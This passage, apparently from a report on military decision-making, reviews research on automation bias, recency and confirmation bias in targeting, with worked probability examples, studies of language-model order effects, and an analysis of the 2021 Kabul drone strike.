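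The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The researchers argue that the gap matters little because identifying airplanes does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022, so civilians surveyed in 2025 might have behaved more like the cadets. They might also have followed the AI more than the 2022 group did, if they had learned just enough about it to become overconfident.

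The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options. A civilian who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. Some of the switches that the researchers counted as automation bias may therefore have been sensible, given what the person knew. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

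However, cadets' skill probably gave them more opportunities to make this error, because only someone whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one. A lack of opportunity therefore does not explain the gap.

The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may have had little to do with machines. They also changed their answers less often than civilians after advice from a human analyst, and neither group treated human and AI advice significantly differently. However, the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Paying attention to a system's testing is a good habit if the description is informative, but in this experiment it was not, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong.

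The experiment measured only commission errors. The researchers could not measure omission errors because participants gave one answer and moved on in rounds without advice. Soldiers who resist wrong advice could still make omission errors.

The stakes were also low. Cadets earned credit for completing the survey, whether or not they answered correctly, and they faced no enemy, waiting commander or queue of other targets. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a serving targeteer may use the same system for months, long enough to stop checking it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

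### Does keeping a first answer show aversion?

The West Point researchers counted a trial as algorithm aversion when a participant received correct AI advice and did not switch answers. They acknowledge that this measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The number of trials suggests that the count also wrongly includes cadets who had already identified the airplane correctly. The advice agreed with them, so they had no reason to switch.

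A rough calculation suggests that cadets accepted correct AI advice more often than civilians did when their first answers were wrong. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 easy trials and switched answers in 29. If their first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, about 59 were wrong, so cadets accepted the correction about half the time. The same calculation for civilians gives 78 switches out of about 382 wrong answers, or about 20 percent.

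First answers were probably less accurate in the test rounds than in practice, because participants had little time and could not see the whole airplane. But even if the cadets had been guessing, they would have accepted about 22 percent of corrections. So the cadets may have been more willing than civilians to accept correct advice when they needed it, as the researchers originally predicted. Rates of about 45 percent in both groups would not show this difference, because cadets had fewer mistakes to correct.

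### Decisions to shoot or strike

Identifying an airplane in a survey is very different from deciding to fire. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 Australian trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each officer watched 12 short clips in which an unknown person approached or walked past friendly troops, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

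Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, even though the task was hard enough that accurate labels could have prevented many mistakes. In one set of clips, trainees were much more likely to decide wrongly when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle.

The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people are more comfortable relying on their own eyes, even when they believe a label is probably accurate. The result resembles the one from Skitka's written scenarios, where the contrary evidence was also in plain view. It is weaker evidence about an analyst who would have to search several databases to check a label. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either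 direction.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is a much larger study of decisions to approve strikes. It used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where collateral damage would be high.

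*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

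This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to targeting software. But comparing two sources of advice shows only which one people prefer. Officers who approved too many strikes, whether a person or software recommended them, would show no preference for software but could still be accepting its errors. Rejecting a strike that software recommends is also not algorithm aversion if the recommendation is wrong.

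It is also unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement. The researchers conclude that explanations led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, but in a real headquarters a detailed explanation could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied what makes officers willing to trust military AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, in which a researcher randomly varies several features of an imaginary product to estimate how much each one matters. In October 2023, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read nine scenarios about a new AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, according to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute.

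On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when the system caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust, but adoption by China or Russia did not.

Most of this looks like good judgment rather than aversion, since officers should trust an inaccurate system less. But one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Lushenko also finds that officers oppose leaving decisions entirely to machines, and notes that this agrees with his earlier study with Robert Sparrow, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024).

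However, stated trust is a poor guide to what people do with a particular recommendation. Skitka's students underrated their automated aid but still followed it. Similarly, an officer who expresses skepticism about AI in a survey might approve a ranked list of targets without checking it.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at U.S. universities. They trusted the AI systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. The caution that West Point cadets showed in the airplane experiment may therefore not be typical of young American officers.

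## When does the latest report count for too much?

An officer who checks every automated recommendation can still misjudge a target because of the order in which the reports about it arrived. Experiments have found recency bias in students, doctors and air defense officers, mostly when the reports conflict. But in one experiment the bias faded as people got more practice and feedback, and officers sometimes show a primacy effect instead, in which the earliest information has the most influence. New reports often deserve more weight than old ones, because targets move and buildings change use.

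### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known account of order effects, the belief-adjustment model, in 1992. In this model, a person starts with a belief and adjusts it for each new item of evidence, without going back over the earlier items. The formula is:

S(k) = S(k−1) + w(k) × [s(x(k)) − R]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(k) | The item of evidence in position k, such as the third report |
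| S(k) | Belief in the hypothesis after that item, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) |
| S(k−1) | Belief just before that item; S(0) is the starting belief |
| s(x(k)) | How strongly the person thinks the item supports the hypothesis, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for) |
| R | The reference point with which the person compares the item |
| w(k) | The weight of the adjustment, from 0 to 1 |

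R is 0 when a person treats each report as evidence for or against a hypothesis, such as "this compound is a command post". When the person is estimating a quantity, such as the number of vehicles inside, R is the current estimate.

The weight depends on what the person already believes:

- If the item falls below R, w(k) = α × S(k−1).
- If the item is above R, w(k) = β × [1 − S(k−1)].

Here α is the person's sensitivity to negative evidence and β is their sensitivity to positive evidence, each between 0 and 1. As a result, the more firmly a person believes something, the more a negative report reduces the belief and the less a positive one adds to it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

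Suppose an analyst thinks the walled compound from the earlier example is equally likely to be a command post or a home, so S(0) is 0.5. An intercepted phone call supports a command post with strength +0.6, and drone footage of children counts against it with strength −0.6. R is 0, and the analyst is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence, so α and β are both 1.

| Order | After the first report | After the second report |
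|---|---|---|
| Call, then footage | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Footage, then call | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The same two reports leave the analyst thinking that the compound is probably a home or probably a command post, depending on their order. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order. The call raised the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, or from even odds to 4 to 1, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The footage is equally strong in the other direction, with a ratio of 1/4, and should bring the odds back to even. In the model, the footage lowers the analyst's belief by 0.48 when it should lower it by 0.30.

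With R at 0, the gap between the two orders is the product of α, β and the sizes of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Two weak reports of strength 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04, so the model predicts the most recency when strong reports contradict each other. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested this prediction and found larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value.

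If the reports agree, the model predicts that their order doesn't matter. An analyst who starts at 0.5 and receives two supporting reports, of strength 0.6 and 0.2, ends at 0.84 whichever comes first.

*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant of the model in which R is the least support a person expects an item to provide, so a weak report in favor of a hypothesis can reduce belief in it. For example, if an undecided analyst expects a strength of at least 0.3 and receives a report of strength 0.1, the formula lowers their belief from 0.5 to 0.4.

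### When the model predicts primacy

The predictions above assume that people revise their belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn argued that when people instead make a single judgment at the end of a short, simple series, they tend to start from the first item and make one adjustment for the rest, which produces primacy. When the items are complicated, people may revise their belief as they read even if they are only asked for a judgment at the end, and this leads to recency again. In a very long series, people may become less sensitive to each new item, which favors the early ones.

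| When people judge | Evidence | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| After each item | Conflicting | Recency |
| After each item | All in one direction | None |
| Once at the end, short and simple | Conflicting or consistent | Primacy |
| Once at the end, complicated | Conflicting | Recency |

*Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), a study of family physicians, supports the prediction for complicated material. The physicians read about a patient with a brief neurological disturbance, a normal brain scan and a history of lung cancer, and estimated the probability of a minor stroke and of a brain tumor. They thought a minor stroke less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than at the beginning. The order affected both more and less experienced physicians, even when they gave only one estimate, after reading the whole case.

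An intelligence cell that revises its assessment whenever a report arrives could give too much weight to the latest report (recency). A commander who reads the same evidence once, in a finished folder, forms a judgment only at the end and could give too much weight to the earliest reports instead (primacy).

Asking for frequent assessments may make recency bias worse. In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) describe experiments in which people saw two contrasting items, such as an appealing and an unappealing advertisement. People rated the second item more extremely if they had also rated the first than if they had only looked at it. The researchers then found a similar effect in opinion surveys with 868 participants. Because participants gave separate opinions rather than weighing evidence about a single question, these findings only indirectly support the idea that a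 headquarters could reduce recency bias by asking for fewer interim judgments.

### Is it a failure of memory?

Recency is unlikely to come simply from forgetting older evidence. Experiments going back to 1963 found that people's beliefs depend little on which items they can recall. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) also provides evidence against simple forgetting. In its experiment, people saw colored beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box that contained either mostly blue or mostly green beads. After each of eight beads, they estimated the probability of each box.

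Participants could see the beads already drawn at the top of the screen, so they did not have to remember them. In the first study, with 151 participants, they still gave higher final estimates for the correct box when most of the beads supporting it came late in the sequence rather than early. The second study gave similar results. A complete log of reports on an analyst's screen may therefore not prevent recency bias.

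Ashinoff and colleagues explain the result with a version of Bayes' rule in which people give too little weight to their previous belief each time they update it. The logarithm of the odds serves as the measure of belief, because it turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

new belief = ω₁ × previous belief + ω₂ × new evidence

If ω₁ is below 1, every update shrinks the contribution of all earlier evidence. The researchers used a value of 0.88 in their simulations. By the eighth bead, seven further updates have reduced the first bead's weight to 0.88⁷, or about 41 percent, of the eighth's.

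The researchers suggest that people have only a noisy internal sense of their previous belief, and that discounting it may be a rational way to deal with the noise. It could also be a sensible habit when the world is changing. In the experiment it still made people's judgments less accurate, because the hidden box stayed the same throughout each trial and an early bead was as informative as a late one. Schreiner et al. (2024), in *Time for an update*, similarly found that people who read a series of invented research results gave the most recent study's outcome more weight than earlier ones.

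### Experiments with officers and soldiers

Crews of Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, have to decide from a few pieces of information whether an aircraft is hostile. Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick (1992), in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*, describe an experiment with Patriot officers on the simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. The order in which officers received the same information could change both how they identified an aircraft and whether they engaged it, but only under certain conditions.

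Adelman's later summary of the research, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, describes order effects in two-person teams as well as individuals. Officers gave more weight to the latest information unless they could explain it away, in which case they gave more weight to the earlier information.

Suppose an aircraft gives a correct friendly radio response and then leaves the corridor reserved for friendly traffic. An officer who has already judged it friendly might assume it has a navigation fault. But if its response to a second radio query is plainly wrong, the officer may find no innocent explanation and reverse the judgment. The belief-adjustment model doesn't easily explain this, because it gives a report the same strength wherever it comes in the sequence. In Adelman's account, the earlier information changes how the officer interprets the later report,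 an effect that overlaps with confirmation bias.

The order of events can also be evidence. An aircraft that leaves the corridor and then returns has behaved differently from one that enters it and then leaves, so an officer who judges the two differently may be reasoning well. It is an error to judge the same aircraft differently because a screen displayed the same facts in another order. Researchers who test officers have to distinguish the order of events from the order of display, or they will count good tactical reasoning as bias.

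In *Information Order and Outcome Framing* (2001), Perrin and colleagues tested experienced US Navy officers on a simulated ship-defense system. The order of information significantly affected the officers' judgments in a way consistent with bias. However, the researchers acknowledged that the officers might have been matching the events to familiar patterns, which could produce the same result.

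A US Army Research Institute study gives a more reassuring result, although it did not test recency directly. In *The Influence of Expertise and Decision Environment on Collective Hypothesis Generation* (Leins, Leonard and colleagues, 2018), 115 soldiers assessed threats in groups of three or four. After each group gave an initial rating, up to four new cues appeared in the picture, one every six seconds. Either the second or the third cue was much more informative than the others. The groups could stop the scenario whenever they wanted to change their assessment.

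Groups stopped earlier when the informative cue came earlier, but they were no more likely to stop at the right moment. This suggests that they were responding to the value of the cue, not just to the latest one. Soldiers with deployment experience timed their reassessments better than those without it, but only in familiar threat scenarios, not in medical ones. The result is weak evidence against recency bias because moving a cue by one position is a mild change, and the timing of a reassessment is not the same as the weight a group gives each cue.

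### Does practice remove the effect?

The most detailed figures come from *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996), in which forty undergraduates played the captain of a warship in a simulator developed for the US Navy. They had to decide whether an approaching plane was friendly or hostile. They learned whether it was on a commercial air route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as a commercial plane. Half of the students always received the route information first, and the other half the radio result.

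The probabilities match those in the worked example. On its own, either clue made the plane 80 percent likely to be friendly if positive and 20 percent likely if negative. When one was positive and the other negative, the correct probability of a friendly plane was 50 percent, whichever clue came first.

Each student made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. They learned many of the probabilities well, but the group that received the positive clue last judged the plane friendly significantly more often for one of the two conflicting combinations. The difference for the other combination was in the same direction but not significant.

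The students then completed a questionnaire about a plane that was off the commercial route but had replied by radio that it was commercial. They rated it as more likely to be friendly if they read about the radio reply last (F(1,38) = 13.41, p < 0.001). By a standard conversion of the F value, order accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained, which is a large effect in psychology. *The relation between order effects and frequency learning in tactical decision making* (1998) reports three more experiments in which both decisions and beliefs showed recency, even when people used the base rates correctly.

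Longer practice gave a different result. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, gave 140 undergraduates a similar naval task with four blocks of 36 training decisions. The students could learn the plane's true identity after each training decision. They also did eight test trials before the first block and eight more after each block, all without feedback.

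Before training, students rated the probability of a friendly plane at an average of 41.9 out of 100 when the positive clue came before the negative one, and 50.8 when the order was reversed. This gap of 8.9 points is much smaller than the 36 points in the worked example. In the belief-adjustment model, fully sensitive people would produce a gap of about 9 points if each clue had a strength of 0.3. The recency effect remained after the first training block but had disappeared after the third, when the students had made 108 practice decisions. Their ratings also moved less in response to each new clue.

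Wang and colleagues criticize the belief-adjustment model for attributing the sensitivities α and β to differences between people that it doesn't explain. They argue that sensitivity to new evidence falls as people gain experience and become more confident in their beliefs. This experiment and the 1996 one may have produced different results because 50 decisions were too little practice. Teaching alone may not remove recency either, since *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* found significant recency even after training designed to help people understand the task.

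A targeting staff may have years of experience but little feedback of this kind. The students could find out a plane's true identity immediately, many times over, and the probabilities never changed. An analyst might wait weeks to learn whether a compound really was a command post, or never find out. Experience without that feedback could increase the analyst's confidence without making their use of evidence more accurate.

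### When newer information should count for more

In the experiments with beads and planes, the truth stayed fixed while the evidence arrived. Real sites change. Suppose that 95 percent of the sites labeled "military" in a database are military on the day someone labels them, and that 3 percent of such sites change to civilian use each year. After ten years, the share that is still military is:

0.95 × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.95 × 0.737 = 0.70

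The label was 95 percent reliable when new and is now about 70 percent reliable, even though nobody made a further mistake. The calculation assumes that no site changes back and that no wrongly labeled site later becomes military.

The age of the label also determines how much a new report should change the analyst's mind. The last column of the table shows the probability that a site is military after a new report that is four times as likely for a civilian site as for a military one.

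| Age of the label | Probability that the site is military | Probability after the new report |
|---|---|---|
| New | 95% | 83% |
| 5 years | 82% | 53% |
| 10 years | 70% | 37% |
| 20 years | 52% | 21% |

An analyst is right to keep a new label but abandon a ten-year-old one in response to the same report. Someone who saw only the final decisions might think the analyst overreacted to the latest news in abandoning the older label.

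The rate at which sites change use often matters more than how accurate the labels were at first. If the original labels had been 99 percent reliable instead of 95 percent, a ten-year-old label would be only 73 percent reliable. If 10 percent of sites changed use each year, as might happen in a city at war, a label that was originally 95 percent reliable would be 33 percent reliable after ten years. Staffs usually don't know this rate exactly, but they could use even a rough estimate to decide which labels to recheck before anyone relies on them.

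### The age of evidence and the time it arrives

The table discounts information according to when someone last observed the site, but recency bias gives more weight to whatever reached the reader most recently. These dates can be years apart, and a staff that confuses them can trust its oldest evidence most.

For example, on Monday an analyst reads a report from a source who visited a building the week before and saw a clinic. On Thursday, another agency sends a folder that labels the building a barracks, based on a ten-year-old satellite image. An analyst with recency bias will lean toward the barracks because the folder arrived last. But the source saw the building much more recently, so the analyst should lean toward the clinic unless there is reason to doubt the source.

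Software can make this mistake more likely. A database may record when someone last edited an entry but not when anyone last observed the place. Correcting the spelling of a street name can then move a ten-year-old assessment to the top of a list sorted by date. Copying an old assessment into a new summary also gives it a new date without adding a new observation. Outdated information about a site is also an issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

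The opposite error is to reject evidence merely because it arrived late. The date of an observation helps only if the reader also considers how quickly that kind of fact changes. Facts about a bridge change much more slowly than facts about a mobile launcher.

### Do planners give the last operation too much weight?

People often accuse generals of preparing to fight the last war. This would be recency bias if planners treated the most recent operation as a better guide to the next one than it is. The evidence that they do this is much weaker than the evidence from identification tasks, and a good deal of it is anecdotal.

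The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015), a report on selecting recruits for the US Army, discusses the deaths of eight climbers in a storm on Mount Everest in 1996. It cites a 2002 analysis by Roberto, who suggested that two expedition leaders underestimated the danger partly because they had enjoyed good weather on past expeditions. Roberto also blamed overconfidence and an unwillingness to turn back after so much effort. The case can illustrate recency bias but can't establish it, because nobody can test whether the leaders would have judged the danger differently if the good seasons had come in a different order.

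The same problem arises in military operations. Suppose the enemy contested two of a force's last ten river crossings, the most recent and the fifth most recent. If all ten are equally relevant, the planners should put the chance that the enemy will contest the next crossing at about 20 percent. If they instead count each crossing 70 percent as much as the one after it, their estimate rises to about 38 percent.

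The planners' estimate alone is not enough to tell whether they are biased or using good judgment. If the enemy has just received new artillery, the latest crossing is more relevant than the earlier ones, and even 38 percent may be too low. If nothing has changed and the latest crossing was unlucky, 20 percent is the better estimate.

A researcher could test for an order effect by giving comparable groups of planners the same ten reports in different orders. To test whether planners overrate the most recent operation, the researcher would also have to vary the dates of the operations and tell the planners how much the enemy had changed in the meantime.

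### Order effects in language models

When a language model ranks or summarizes reports, their order and dates can affect the result before any analyst reads it. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages of text and asked seven models to rank the passages by relevance to a search query. All seven tended to move passages with newer dates up the list, though larger models showed less of this bias. The average publication year of the top ten results shifted forward by as much as 4.78 years.

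The dates were invented, so they contained no information about which passage best answered the query. In a real archive, some preference for newer documents may be useful, for the same reasons that apply to ageing labels. But a model may apply that preference to every kind of fact, or mistake the date of a document for the date of the observation in it. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are well behind today's best, so current systems may show a smaller effect.

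A report's position in a language model's input can also matter. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The models generally did best when that document was near the beginning or end, and worse when it was in the middle. This pattern combines primacy and recency, but its cause differs from that of the human effects, because a language model does not revise a stated belief after each document unless instructed to.

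Neither experiment used military reports, so neither shows how often a targeting system would make such errors. But if a similar system summarized a hundred reports about a compound, it might leave out the one that mentioned children because it came fiftieth in the input. An analyst who read only the summary could not tell that the report existed.

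## How does an early judgment shape the evidence a staff sees?

Through confirmation bias, an early judgment can affect what a staff looks for, how it interprets ambiguous evidence, and how much weight it gives to contrary evidence. Unlike recency bias, which makes a staff change its mind too easily, confirmation bias makes it too slow to change. In experiments, analysts usually recognized contrary reports but gave them too little weight. Official inquiries blamed confirmation bias for two mistaken US-led strikes, in Syria in 2016 and Kabul in 2021, in which people took ambiguous behavior as a sign of the enemy they expected.

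### Choosing, interpreting and discounting evidence

Suppose software has tagged the walled compound from the earlier example, and the cell now puts the odds at 2 to 1 that it is a command post. The cell can ask a drone crew to look for an antenna or for children. If 60 in 100 command posts have a visible antenna, but so do 40 in 100 homes, seeing an antenna would raise the probability of a command post only from 67 to 75 percent, and seeing none would lower it only to 57 percent. With the earlier figures for children, seeing them would lower the probability to 33 percent, and seeing none would raise it to 89 percent. Either answer about the antenna leaves a command post more likely than not, so a cell that asks only about antennas won't learn anything that should change its mind. It also misses the stronger support it would get if the crew saw no children.

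Looking for support is not always a mistake. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues acknowledge in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004) that it may be the only way to find a crucial counterexample when a hypothesis is still vague. It also does less harm if the cell records what the crew fails to find. Suppose the crew checks for five independent features, each as informative as the antenna, and finds three. Together, the five results should raise the probability to 75 percent. If the crew reports only the three features it found, the commander will put it at 87 percent.

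A confident staff is also right to stop looking and use the drone elsewhere if no plausible result would change its decision. But it may be confident only because it hasn't thought of another explanation. CIA's *Strategies for Analytical Judgment* (1999) says analysts too often choose the first hypothesis that seems good enough, a habit called satisficing. A staff with only one explanation in mind can't estimate a likelihood ratio, because it has nothing to compare that explanation with.

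Prior beliefs also affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence, and up to a point they should. A box that two men carry into the compound is more likely to contain military radios if the compound is a command post. But if men carry boxes into homes just as often, seeing a box has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the cell's estimate at 67 percent. The reasoning becomes circular when the cell decides that the box holds radios because it already believes the compound is a command post, and then counts the radios as new evidence for that belief. If it gives each box a ratio of 2, three boxes will wrongly raise its estimate from 67 to 94 percent.

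Finally, a staff can recognize that a report contradicts its view and still give the report too little weight. A well-founded belief should often survive a contrary report, but with less confidence. If the odds of a command post are 20 to 1 (95 percent), the footage of children should reduce them to 5 to 1 (83 percent). The cell can reasonably still believe the command post is there, though 83 percent may not be enough to justify a strike. It can also reasonably ask whether the enemy staged the scene, as long as it is equally suspicious of reports that support its view.

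### Experiments with analysts

Army intelligence analysts showed this uneven suspicion in an experiment reported in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989). The analysts worked in pairs on a realistic battlefield scenario. Each pair judged which of three routes the enemy would probably use to attack and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The pair then received three batches of 15 reports and made a new estimate after each batch. In every batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. At the end, the analysts rated how strongly each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted their preferred route.

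The reports favored neither of the two leading routes, but the analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had first chosen. They looked for confirming evidence and gave it significantly more weight than contrary evidence. They usually recognized contrary reports as contrary, but often rated them as neutral and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

Some of the rise in confidence could have been justified. An analyst who began by giving the three routes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and then correctly ruled out the third, should end at 62.5 percent for the first. The unequal weights are better evidence of bias, because the analysts had the same number of reports for and against their choice.

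Cheikes and colleagues tested whether the effect would appear in a different kind of analysis. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the experiment in a journal four years later, as *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*. The participants were 24 employees of a research and development company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. They read 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Investigators have never settled its cause. After each batch of 15 items, participants divided 100 points among three explanations: that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had produced a spark, or that the gun captain had planted a device. They also rated each item from −2 (strongly against an explanation) to +2 (strongly for it). Half of them entered these ratings in a structured matrix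 as they read, and the rest rated the items at the end.

The more points participants had given an explanation, the more strongly they tended to rate the next batch of evidence in its favor, with a combined correlation of 0.31. For example, they might give +2 to an item that supported their preferred explanation and only +1 to a comparable item that supported another. They rarely reversed an item's meaning, and only 14 of 984 ratings pointed the opposite way from the researchers' own. The correlation was weaker among participants with intelligence experience (0.23) than among those without it (0.47), but significant in both groups.

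Prior knowledge could also produce this kind of correlation. An engineer who knows a lot about static electricity might, because of that knowledge, give the friction explanation many points early on and rate later evidence for friction highly. The experiment can't fully separate this effect from confirmation bias, because the researchers did not assign people their early beliefs.

If the main problem is that analysts underweight contrary evidence, asking whether they have considered it may achieve little, because they can truthfully answer yes. It is better to ask how much each contrary report lowered their confidence, and whether a supporting report of the same quality would have raised it by as much.

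The experiment also produced a hint of primacy, the opposite of recency. The early evidence favored the ramming and planted-device explanations. Later items counted against both, and by the researchers' ratings, friction ended up with the best ratio of supporting to contradicting evidence. Participants still gave ramming the most points on average. Cheikes and colleagues consider this result weak because participants often disagreed with those ratings. They suggest that recency may be more common in experiments with only a few pieces of evidence. This fits Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that people become less sensitive to new items in a very long series. A staff that has received hundreds of reports over several days of an operation may therefore be more at risk from its first impression than from its latest message.

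The researchers supplied the reports in both experiments, so the results show more about how people weigh evidence than about how they choose it. In *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Cook and Smallman (2008) studied how Navy trainees choose evidence and explored graphical displays of evidence as decision support.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan affiliate, killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at a gate of Kabul airport during the US evacuation. Three days later, a US drone strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes the inquiry into the strike ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led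 the inquiry and interviewed 29 people, including 22 directly involved in the strike.

The strike team expected another attack at any moment. General Kenneth McKenzie (2021), the head of U.S. Central Command, told reporters that the team had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in 36 hours. Some matched the drone surveillance and some conflicted with it. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. The team therefore sent up to six drones to watch a compound that it believed ISIS-K planners were using.

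A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an American aid group. The team followed him for about eight hours. At 4:51 p.m. he backed into a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport, and two minutes later a missile hit the car.

The table combines three accounts of the Kabul strike. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 pages of an earlier Central Command investigation that detail the analysts' reasons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports on General Said's briefing, where the bag came up. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a critique of the inquiry, identifies the man in the courtyard.

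| What the team saw | How it interpreted this | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone handing over a computer bag at the first stop | A link to the airport bombing, in which the attacker used a computer bag | Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop |
| An "erratic route" with many stops | An attempt to avoid cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully loading the trunk | Explosives | He was taking home containers of water |
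| A man in the courtyard | An accomplice | The man was Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | A propane tank had probably ignited |

The first four observations would all be unsurprising if the driver were an ordinary worker, so each should have changed the odds very little. The car was also weak evidence, because the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan, according to Just Security. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 50 cars visiting the compound belonged to the plot, that the plotters' car was certain to be a white Corolla, and that one in five other cars was also one. A white Corolla would then have about a 9 percent chance of being the plotters' car, which is easily high enough to justify following it but far too low to justify a strike.

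McKenzie stressed that "this was not a rushed strike", because the team had cross-checked what it saw against the intelligence for eight hours. But watching for longer helps only if some of what the team might see would count as evidence against a threat. If the team takes careful driving as a sign that the driver is hiding something, and erratic driving as a sign that he is evading surveillance, eight hours of driving can only add to its suspicion.

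General Said's inquiry concluded that "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" led to the deaths. Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that the inquiry used "confirmation bias" to mean that the team concluded too quickly that what it saw matched the intelligence. General Said told reporters that the same activity "could also be very benign". He wanted someone in the strike cell whose job was to raise that possibility.

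However, he did not think confirmation bias had started the error. He thought it was reasonable to treat the car as a vehicle of interest, and that the mistake probably lay in linking the intelligence to a specific house and car. The original reports may have been right about a different car. Khan describes a rocket attack on the airport the next day, launched from a white Toyota about 200 meters from the suspected compound.

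The team also missed evidence that civilians were present. Footage from two minutes before the launch shows signs of a child at the compound, though General Said considered this easy to miss in real time. Khan reports that CIA drone footage also showed children moments before impact. According to Just Security, the CIA's analysts sat elsewhere and their warning did not reach the operators in time. The team also did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid group's office. Some of these mistakes resulted from poor communication and incomplete records, so a team with no fixed idea about the car could have made them too.

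The public findings do not mention recency bias, so any role for it is an inference. The bombing three days earlier may have made the computer bag seem more significant than it was, but a recent attack, combined with intelligence about another, was a good reason to expect danger. One witness told investigators that the last report before the strike had indicated that the airport attack was delayed until the next day. The team went ahead because it was afraid of losing the target. Recency bias would probably have led it to give that report too much weight and wait.

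### The strike near Deir ez-Zor

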